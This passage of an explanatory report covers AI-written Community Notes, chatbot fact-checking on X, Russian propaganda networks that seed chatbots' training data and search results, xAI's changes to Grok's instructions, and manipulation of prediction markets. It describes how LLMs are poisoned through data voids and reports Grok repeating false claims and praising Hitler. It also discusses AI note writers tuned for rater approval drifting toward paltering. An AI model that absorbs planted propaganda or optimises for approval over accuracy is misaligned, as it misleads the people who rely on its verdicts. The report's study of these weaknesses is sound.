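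The total effect is much smaller because notes arrive late. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, and that roughly 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then. If a note cuts the remaining reposts by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of all reposts (0.2 × 46%). Professional fact-checkers can be even slower. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

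Accurate notes often never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about American elections in 2024. CBS News reports that accurate corrections were not displayed on 209 of them, or 74%. That count doesn't separate notes that one side rejected from notes that too few people rated.

A case from Los Angeles is clearer evidence of rejection. A right-wing influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating California's vote counts, and others took the changing numbers as proof that officials had rigged the mayoral election against Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and fact-checkers quickly covered it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed. DiResta,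 who has studied election rumours for years, blames the need for consensus.

The partisan note in the worked example would also have failed if it had been true. Community Notes therefore favours truth mainly on questions where each side will accept an unwelcome correction. If one side won't, X shows the false post without a note.

### Letting AI write and people rate

Writing a note takes research, and few volunteers do much of it. In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed that LLMs write notes alongside people, but that only people rate them. The ratings would also be used to train the models to write notes people found helpful. X admitted the first AI writer that September.

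Two early evaluations seem to disagree about how well AI notes did. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 31,464 AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, about 7% of all notes in that period. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

| Study | AI notes that appeared | Human notes that appeared |
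|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first comparison favors the AI writers, because X gives them posts that users have already flagged as suspect, while people can write notes on any post. The second puts them at a disadvantage, because X released posts to the AI only after enough users had flagged them, so human notes often came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and the formula holds back notes with few ratings.

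Individual ratings avoid some of these problems. Li and Bakker found that AI notes scored about 10 points out of 100 higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning ones. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Raters also described the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. The AI notes' advantage was large on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

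These are measures of approval, so they show that AI can write notes that appeal across political lines, not that its notes are more accurate. Accuracy may be hard to achieve. DiResta's own AI writer often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official has already published, because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. An LLM also cannot visit a counting centre to check whether a new rumour is true.

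### How X came to write most of the notes

The share of visible notes written by AI grew quickly. In late 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to an analysis described by Columbia Journalism Review. The news site Indicator found that by May 2026 eight accounts wrote 50.3% of them. It described the people behind such accounts as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

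DiResta (2026) and two colleagues report in *Briefing* that six accounts run by X and powered by its Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI notes in September 2026, and 55% of all the notes that X showed. They point out that Community Notes was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company but has given it much of that power back.

Human raters still limit what X can do with this power. If its AI writer produced a biased note, raters on the other side could reject it. But raters can't approve a note that nobody wrote, and in June 2026 no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a visible one. X could therefore leave many false posts uncorrected by quietly stopping its writer from covering certain subjects. There is no evidence that it has done so. X has published the writer's code, and Miller and colleagues say that the writer uses the same public interface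 and obeys the same quotas as everyone else's. But outsiders have to pay for the search tools and models that X's engineers can use for free.

AI writing has increased the supply of corrections. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. But DiResta and colleagues report that 88% of proposed notes still lack enough ratings, about the same share as three years earlier. LLMs have made notes easy to write, so human attention for rating them is now the scarcer resource.

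### Raters who work together

Hiding a note is easier than promoting one, because it takes objections from only one camp. In the worked example, a single extra "not helpful" rating would lower the bridging note's score from 0.41 to 0.39 and hide it. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters who made up about 20% of all raters could suppress every helpful note of the kind they targeted, without affecting other notes.

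A real attempt during the 2024 British election involved far fewer people. Five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. Indicator found that the accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts, and that an unusually high proportion of the notes later disappeared. Some of the group's objections were justified, and other raters may have influenced the results, so the five accounts may not have caused all the removals. Nobody has established who ran the accounts.

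To promote a note, manipulators must fake agreement across political lines. Selvam and colleagues at Stanford and X simulated accounts that first built rating histories typical of people with different politics and then all supported the same note. Fewer than ten such ratings could push between 7% and 11% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts. They tested only the core formula, without X's other protections or the genuine raters who would notice a bad note once it appeared.

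As a defence, X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors to give, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can no longer count on choosing which notes their accounts rate. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000. A political campaign could easily afford that, but it would also have to keep a thousand accounts from looking coordinated, and X searches for groups of accounts that rate alike.

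LLMs could help such accounts read notes and vote consistently in character. The saving would be small at first, since Selvam and colleagues value the labour for ten ratings at 50 cents. Very large numbers of AI-run accounts would be a greater danger, because asking a random sample of contributors is useful only while most of them are real people. Selvam and colleagues reported no AI-run raters on X, and no platform with community notes offers a public interface for submitting ratings automatically.

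All these methods work as well against true notes as against false ones. The defences don't favour true notes either, because they test whether agreement is genuine, not whether the note is right.

### Notes trained to please raters

An AI writer can also win approval without any fake accounts, by learning what raters like. X's Community Writer selects for approval at several stages:

1. A version of X's Grok model, trained on data about which notes people found helpful, drafts a note, as does a standard version of Grok.
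2. Another model predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful, and the system discards drafts that seem likely to fail.
3. After submission, a further model reads the ratings as they arrive and can delete an unpopular note after as few as three.

In June 2026 the system drafted roughly 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which X showed about 3,600. This saves volunteers' time, because the system produced 41% of proposed notes but used only 22% of ratings. It also resembles RLHF, with raters' approval as the reward, so it could likewise favour notes that only look right.

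Community Notes has two safeguards that Wen and colleagues' experiments lacked: raters can open the source, and some have a political motive to look for mistakes. X's AI note writer also compares screenshots of a post's pictures or video with screenshots of the cited page. But a rater who never opens the link counts as much as one who reads it carefully. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that after the formula adjusts for ideology, all raters have equal influence on a note's quality score.

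A dishonest deployer could use the same feedback to learn which wording satisfies both sides, because successful AI writers can see their ratings in real time, broken down by the raters' viewpoints. The most likely result is paltering, since true statements with a genuine source give hostile raters little to object to. Nobody could detect this from higher ratings, because the training aims to raise them. Independent fact-checkers would have to grade a sample of AI notes, as researchers did with the notes on vaccines.

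### Rules on X and Meta

By late 2026, to qualify for display, a note on X needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and at least four helpful ratings from each side. X briefly holds a qualifying note before showing it. The note's status can change for two weeks after it is written, and then X locks the status.

Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can run an AI writer, and X labels the writer's notes as AI-generated for raters. A new writer first submits 50 notes for automatic checks. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a test for abuse, and enough of them must resemble notes that people have found helpful. None of these checks shows that a source supports the note. The writer then starts with a limit of about 10 notes a day, which can rise to 500 if raters approve enough of them.

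Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and introduced a notes system based on X's published algorithm on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* requires every note to include a supporting link and doesn't allow edits after submission. Unlike a "false" rating from Meta's fact-checkers, a note does not reduce a post's reach.

Meta's notes also cover far fewer posts than its fact-checking labels. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares about 50,000 notes in a year and a half in the United States with more than 49 million pieces of content that received fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. This is probably mainly because Meta's software can copy a label to every duplicate of a false claim, while volunteers have to write and rate a separate note for each post. The comparison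 is rough because the European market is larger, but market size can't explain a nearly thousandfold gap. Copying approved notes to duplicates might therefore increase coverage more than writing new ones faster.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Contributors could sign up, but the public could not yet see any notes, and professional fact-checking continued there during the test. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement for professional fact-checking, partly because note writers often rely on professional fact-checks as sources.

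## AI fact-checkers and propaganda aimed at them

Someone who doubts a post on X can tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a reply and ask "is this true?" Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that this was the most common message people sent to Grok in its first six months on X. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check. Grok typically answered within a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts ever had a visible Community Note, which typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question.

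Grok can also confirm true posts, which Community Notes cannot do because X shows only notes that label a post misleading. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok labeled either true or false, it labeled 51.4% true. Those are Grok's own verdicts, but a rival chatbot, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones in a sample of cases it could resolve. People therefore seem to doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones.

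### How often the verdicts are right

For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They compared a sample of the chatbots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren give figures from the study's September 2026 revision, which used a larger sample.

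| Comparison | Posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's bot and a fact-checker | 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and a fact-checker | 100 | 57.7% |
| Two fact-checkers | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok-3 and a fact-checker (revision) | 188 | 57.9% |
| Two fact-checkers (revision) | 188 | 59.3% |

The professionals disagreed with one another almost as often as Grok disagreed with them, so its 58% agreement rate doesn't mean it was wrong 42% of the time. In the first sample, the bots did significantly worse than a second professional would have, but in the revision, Grok-3 did almost as well. Part of that improvement may be due to which version of Grok the researchers tested, since the versions that developers can access directly had already done better than the public bot.

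Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. The answer a user gets to a disputed question can therefore depend on which bot they ask.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as have professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters.

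A chatbot checks a claim much better when it can draw on a professional's check of the same claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, all since superseded, on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. The models' scores could range from 0 to 1, with penalties for both wrong labels and missed ones. Random guessing would score at most about 0.17, and models working from memory scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Web search helped only moderately. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model scored 0.90.

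Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, however, so the high score mainly shows that a model can find and repeat a published verdict. The low scores also exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, who rarely need to know whether a claim is "false" or only "mostly false".

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested newer models without this help. Since February 2026 its reporters have put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their own article. The models made multiple errors, such as accepting that AI-generated political banners were real and that footage from elsewhere came from Iran or Israel. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok among about 130,000 posts. According to ASL19's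 *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes missed manipulated images during the 2026 war, and some of its accurate answers cited professional fact-checkers.

Users often have little to check an AI fact-checker's verdict against. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% gave no evidence.

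### How a verdict changes what people believe

An accurate checker can still do harm if people react badly to its mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people judged 40 political headlines, some with a fact-check from an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not improve people's discernment, the gap between how much they believed true headlines and how much they believed false ones. Fact-checks by humans did improve it.

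People believed true headlines less when the chatbot wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure about them, perhaps because they expected it to reject anything false. These losses offset the gains from its correct verdicts. Participants who chose to see the checks became more likely to believe false headlines but not true ones, though this is weaker evidence because people who choose to look may differ from those who don't.

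Later experiments have been more encouraging. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI had helped produce them. Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity to 1,592 Americans. The checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

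The 2024 result was therefore probably due more to a weak checker than to AI fact-checking itself. Its finding about mistakes still applies, because people who trust a checker's correct verdicts also tend to trust its wrong ones. Long-term reliance may also weaken people's own judgment. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes an MIT study that followed 67 people for four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news with a chatbot's help, but did worse on their own afterward.

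### Writing propaganda for chatbots to read

If millions of people accept a chatbot's verdicts, a propagandist can try to sway them by changing the chatbot's answers. The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that translate and republish material from pro-Kremlin sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the news-site rating company NewsGuard, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They argue that the articles are really aimed at software, and quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

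Such pages can reach a chatbot in two ways:

- Training data: developers collect text from the web, and a model trained on it may absorb claims that appear often enough. This is slow, since nothing changes until developers train a new model, and the pages are a tiny part of the total. But a claim that does get in is hard to remove. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) points out that Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda pages, and developers use Wikipedia heavily for training.
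- Live search: many chatbots look up recent pages and write their answer from what they find. A false page can affect answers on the day it appears, but only if the search returns it and the chatbot believes it.

When a chatbot uses live search, propaganda has more influence on its answers where there is less reliable coverage. One more propaganda page rarely matters when a thousand reliable pages discuss the question, but if the only page on the subject is false, the chatbot can either base its answer on that page or report that it found no reliable answer. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void.

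### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. The researchers asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The researchers also checked whether each answer cited a Pravda site. The table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how much these citations depended on the question.

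| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on widely covered claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching obscure Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

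Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site treated its claim with some caution, and only four used the site to support the claim. But about a third of the rest presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network was spreading, many of them too obscure for other outlets to have covered, so it tested chatbots under the worst conditions. Alyukov and colleagues added questions that reliable sources had answered many times, which lowered the average. They concluded that chatbots repeat Kremlin claims mainly because of data voids, and found little sign of successful "grooming", or deliberate manipulation of the models.

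The subjects of the questions can't explain the whole difference, though. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those would have been 13%, still far below a third. The wording probably mattered too. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions and requested a list of sources. They criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots had flagged as false, although the published breakdown puts those in a separate category. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and some of the others may have been weaker.

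Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations, since a void is a weakness and grooming is an attempt to exploit it. Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, also suggests this. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would focus on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without aiming at them.

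### What happened in 2026

By 2026 there was better evidence of deliberate planning. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for reference sites resembling Wikipedia that would influence search engines and chatbots. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 pages. The company built at least three such sites, including some aimed at Armenia, before their hosting provider blocked them. The documents do not show whether the plan changed any chatbot's answers.

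Three studies measure how well chatbots now resist propaganda. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

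| Study | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives on propaganda questions, and fewer on ordinary ones |
| Demos | 3,000 from five models | About 17% supported the outlet's claims, and 31% used them without naming their origin |
| GDI | 128 each from two models | About 20% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 34% (Mistral Large) presented the claim as true |

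The rates rise as reliable coverage becomes scarcer, which the data void explanation predicts. But the studies also differed in the models and definitions they used, so they don't prove that explanation.

Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide to the answers people will get to general questions about Ukraine, but it may be too reassuring about fact-checking. People ask Grok whether a claim is true because they have just seen it, so a propagandist who spreads a rumour on X also prompts the questions about it. Those questions arrive when the rumour is new and nobody reliable has written about it.

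The extreme case is an invented event, such as the capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which Russian state media reported and GDI says never happened. Newspapers don't usually report that a village has not fallen, so the false reports had no competing coverage. Across eight queries, Mistral's answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude also repeated the Russian claim, but named its source and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

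Claude's answer resembles the reasoning of Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who treats silence as information. If a village had fallen, several independent sources would probably have reported it, so their silence counts against the claim. A chatbot that reasons this way can avoid being misled by a false page even in a data void.

Blocking known propaganda sites seems less effective. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers; with it, they appeared for only one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34), probably because other sites had repeated the same claims. The sample is small.

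### Changes by the owner

A propagandist has to get past a chatbot's training and its search engine, but the owner can rewrite its instructions. The instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot, have been changed several times. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI manager blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation, and the company began to publish the instructions.

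That July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted the line and later mostly blamed a separate set of old instructions that had been active for 16 hours.

A change of tone can affect a chatbot's accuracy. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) audited older chatbots and found that most answered questions about conspiracy theories with facts, but Grok-2 Mini in "Fun Mode" largely joked and took no position on whether the theories were true.

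None of this shows that Musk's politics have determined Grok's verdicts in general. He supported Trump's 2024 campaign, yet in 2025 Grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts. Users noticed all three changes quickly because the results were so crude.

A careful owner could do more damage by altering only a few verdicts. Suppose 1% of requests concern the owner's companies, and the owner falsifies the verdict on every one of those requests. Overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and a random sample of 188 posts would contain about two of the altered verdicts. Published instructions help outsiders catch this, but don't show what the owner changed in training or which pages the search engine leaves out.

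### One checker for everyone

A single improvement to a widely trusted fact-checker helps every honest user. If xAI makes Grok better at recognising old war footage, everyone who asks about such footage gets a better answer. But anyone who can alter Grok also reaches all of its users at once. Users who trust Grok, perhaps because it has been accurate on other subjects, are then more likely to believe the altered answers, and those who have settled on one checker may be slow to leave it.

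A popular AI fact-checker may also weaken human fact-checking. Zhou and Hou found, according to Indicator, that requests for Community Notes, the number of contributors, and the number of notes and ratings they submitted all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Other changes at X could have contributed. If chatbots replace human fact-checkers, they will also lose some of the published fact-checks that make their answers accurate.

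Asking a second chatbot is a good defence against an owner who rewrites its own chatbot's instructions, because xAI can't rewrite Perplexity's. It is a weaker defence against a data void, because different companies' chatbots search much the same web. Alyukov and colleagues found that several chatbots supported the same false claims when asked the same questions. A user who compares two chatbots may therefore take their agreement as confirmation when both relied on the same false page.

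## AI forecasting and prediction markets

Forecasts are easier to check than most kinds of analysis, because an election result or an inflation figure eventually shows whose forecast was right. This makes it possible to reward forecasters for honesty without knowing what they believe.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

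Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance.

| Stated forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For any belief *b* and stated forecast *f*:

*expected penalty = b × (1 − b) + (f − b)²*

The first part comes from uncertainty that the forecaster can't avoid. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if *f* equals *b*. The gap between forecast and outcome has to be squared, because otherwise the rule would reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the gap itself, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

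The rule works only on people who care about their score. A lobbyist who is paid to say 90% may accept an extra penalty of 0.04.

### What a track record reveals

A listener can adjust the lobbyist's forecasts if she has his track record. If events he called 90% likely happened 70% of the time, she can treat his next "90%" as 70%, whatever his motives.

Luck affects scores so much that she would need about 84 independent questions of this kind before the expected gap between him and an honest forecaster reached twice its standard error. Collecting enough evidence is easier with AI forecasters, because a tester can put hundreds of questions to each of them. They must all get the same questions, since a forecaster can build a fine record on easy ones. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the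 sun will rise.

A track record gives much less protection against a forecaster who seldom lies. Someone who believes 10% and says 90% can expect a penalty of 0.73 instead of 0.09. Over 100 questions, one such lie raises the average penalty by only 0.0064, and the 99 honest answers make it more convincing. The AI advisers who earned trust with four right answers before arguing for a wrong one had the same advantage. Listeners should therefore separately check a forecaster's record on subjects where the forecaster has something to gain.

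### AI against professional forecasters

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, October 2026). No AI had won it before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best LLMs couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

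Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a user who picks a bot without checking its record may get a much worse forecast.

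The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's test for comparing AI with them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that on questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. On this part of the test, a program that copied the price would look as good as the best humans and AIs, so a tie between them doesn't show that either added information beyond the market price.

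The results also cover mostly ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the year ended, and it solved one that September.

### How a manipulator can improve a market

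Prediction markets reward accurate forecasters with money. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Someone who thinks the real chance is higher expects to profit by buying, and the purchase pushes the price up.

Anyone with enough money can also push the price in the wrong direction. The journalist Matthew Yglesias worried that coal and oil companies would willingly lose money in a market on climate change if the resulting price weakened support for clean energy laws. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators* that their money would make the market more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, had set out the argument as a mathematical model. A simplified example shows how it works:

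1. An event has a 60% chance, and a manipulator pushes the price from 60 cents to 70.
2. A contract that pays $1 if the event does *not* happen now costs 30 cents, though it is worth 40 on average.
3. Anyone who knows the real chance can buy these contracts and expect to gain 10 cents on each, at the manipulator's expense.
4. Traders who expect manipulation therefore do more research and bet more, which pushes the price back and can correct other errors too.

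If a manipulator pushes a contract's price 10 cents below its fair value, a trader who spends $5,000 on research can recover that cost by buying 50,000 contracts. Without the manipulator, the price would already have been about right, and the trader would have earned nothing from the research.

Traders can cancel out the average effect of manipulation without knowing what price the manipulator wants. If they know that manipulators push prices up by 5 cents on average, they allow for those 5 cents. The unpredictable part still moves prices, which makes research profitable.

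Hanson accepts that any particular purchase raises the price if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. But he claims that a market where people expect manipulation is more accurate than one where they don't, when averaged over everything manipulators might want.

The model assumes that traders don't mind risk, have unlimited money and pay no trading costs. It also assumes a single manipulator whose aims are unrelated to the truth, and that everyone knows how strongly he wants to move the price. Real traders run out of money, and a manipulator who knows the truth may want to hide it.

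### Laboratory and field tests

*Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* describes an early experiment in which some traders had a stake in what outside observers predicted. These traders tried to move prices, but there was no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, objected that manipulators in such studies bore their own trading losses. In their harsher test, eight traders each received a hint, correct two times in three, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Sixteen of the 20 rounds also included a manipulator who knew the asset's true value and held a third of all the money. They paid the manipulator only for misleading the observers, regardless of trading losses.

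In two sessions without manipulators, average prices correlated at 0.69 and 0.59 with the price that all the hints together would justify. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so the price carried essentially no information. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one session of each kind. But the result fits the theory, because the experiment broke two of Hanson and Oprea's assumptions. Honest traders had too little money to correct the price, and the manipulator's trades systematically opposed the truth.

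Offers to buy or sell that nobody had yet accepted remained informative, so a careful observer could still learn from them. In the model in Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a manipulator who doesn't care about losses imitates a trader with strong evidence, and other traders can't tell the two apart. Huang and Shoham suggest limiting how far a single trade can move the price. This limit would also slow down a trader who had real news.

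*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a field experiment on 817 markets on the site Manifold. The researchers randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more trading or a matching market elsewhere were harder to move. Manifold's users could only give their winnings to charity, but a follow-up with withdrawable money gave broadly similar results.

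This shows that manipulation can last, but it doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea. They claim that traders do more research when they expect manipulators, and traders on Manifold had no particular reason to expect any. Testing this claim would require announcing in some markets that a manipulator might be active, then checking whether those markets became more accurate.

### Buying a headline

A manipulator may need to distort a market's price for only a few hours, because news organisations now quote market odds alongside polls, and an article quoting the distorted odds stays online after the price recovers.

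*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) matched news articles with 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets. In the days after one-sided trading sharply moved a market's odds, articles quoted those odds about 33% more often than usual. The same news may have caused both the trading and the articles, so the increase is not evidence that anyone bought coverage.

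They also estimated what a quoted move would cost:

*cost per quoted move = cost of moving the price 5 points ÷ chance that the news then quotes it*

The resulting cost was about $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists seldom quote the markets that are cheap to move. Few individuals could afford that, but a presidential campaign could.

Manipulators are hard to tell from confident gamblers. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a French trader whose $45 million bet temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds in 2024. Trump won, so the bet moved the price towards the eventual outcome, and its size doesn't show whether the trader meant to manipulate the market or expected Trump to win.

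### Changing the outcome instead of the price

Hanson and Oprea's informed traders profit because the manipulator can't change the event being bet on, but on some contracts a manipulator can. From February 2026, Polymarket let people bet on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over the next five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the launch, one-sided trading of Bitcoin on a large exchange rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each bet closed. Part of the resulting price change then reversed, as would happen if traders were pushing the price just long enough to win.

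A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when unusually heavy late trading went against it. Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million from these late bets, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified these accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky.

In August, Polymarket began settling the bets using Bitcoin's average price over the final 60 seconds, which cut the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth. The suspicious trading largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Accounts picked for past profits would tend to do worse later anyway, so the drop in suspicious trading is better evidence than the drop in profits. It shows that a small change in a market's rules can remove a manipulator's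 advantage.

### Insiders and AI traders

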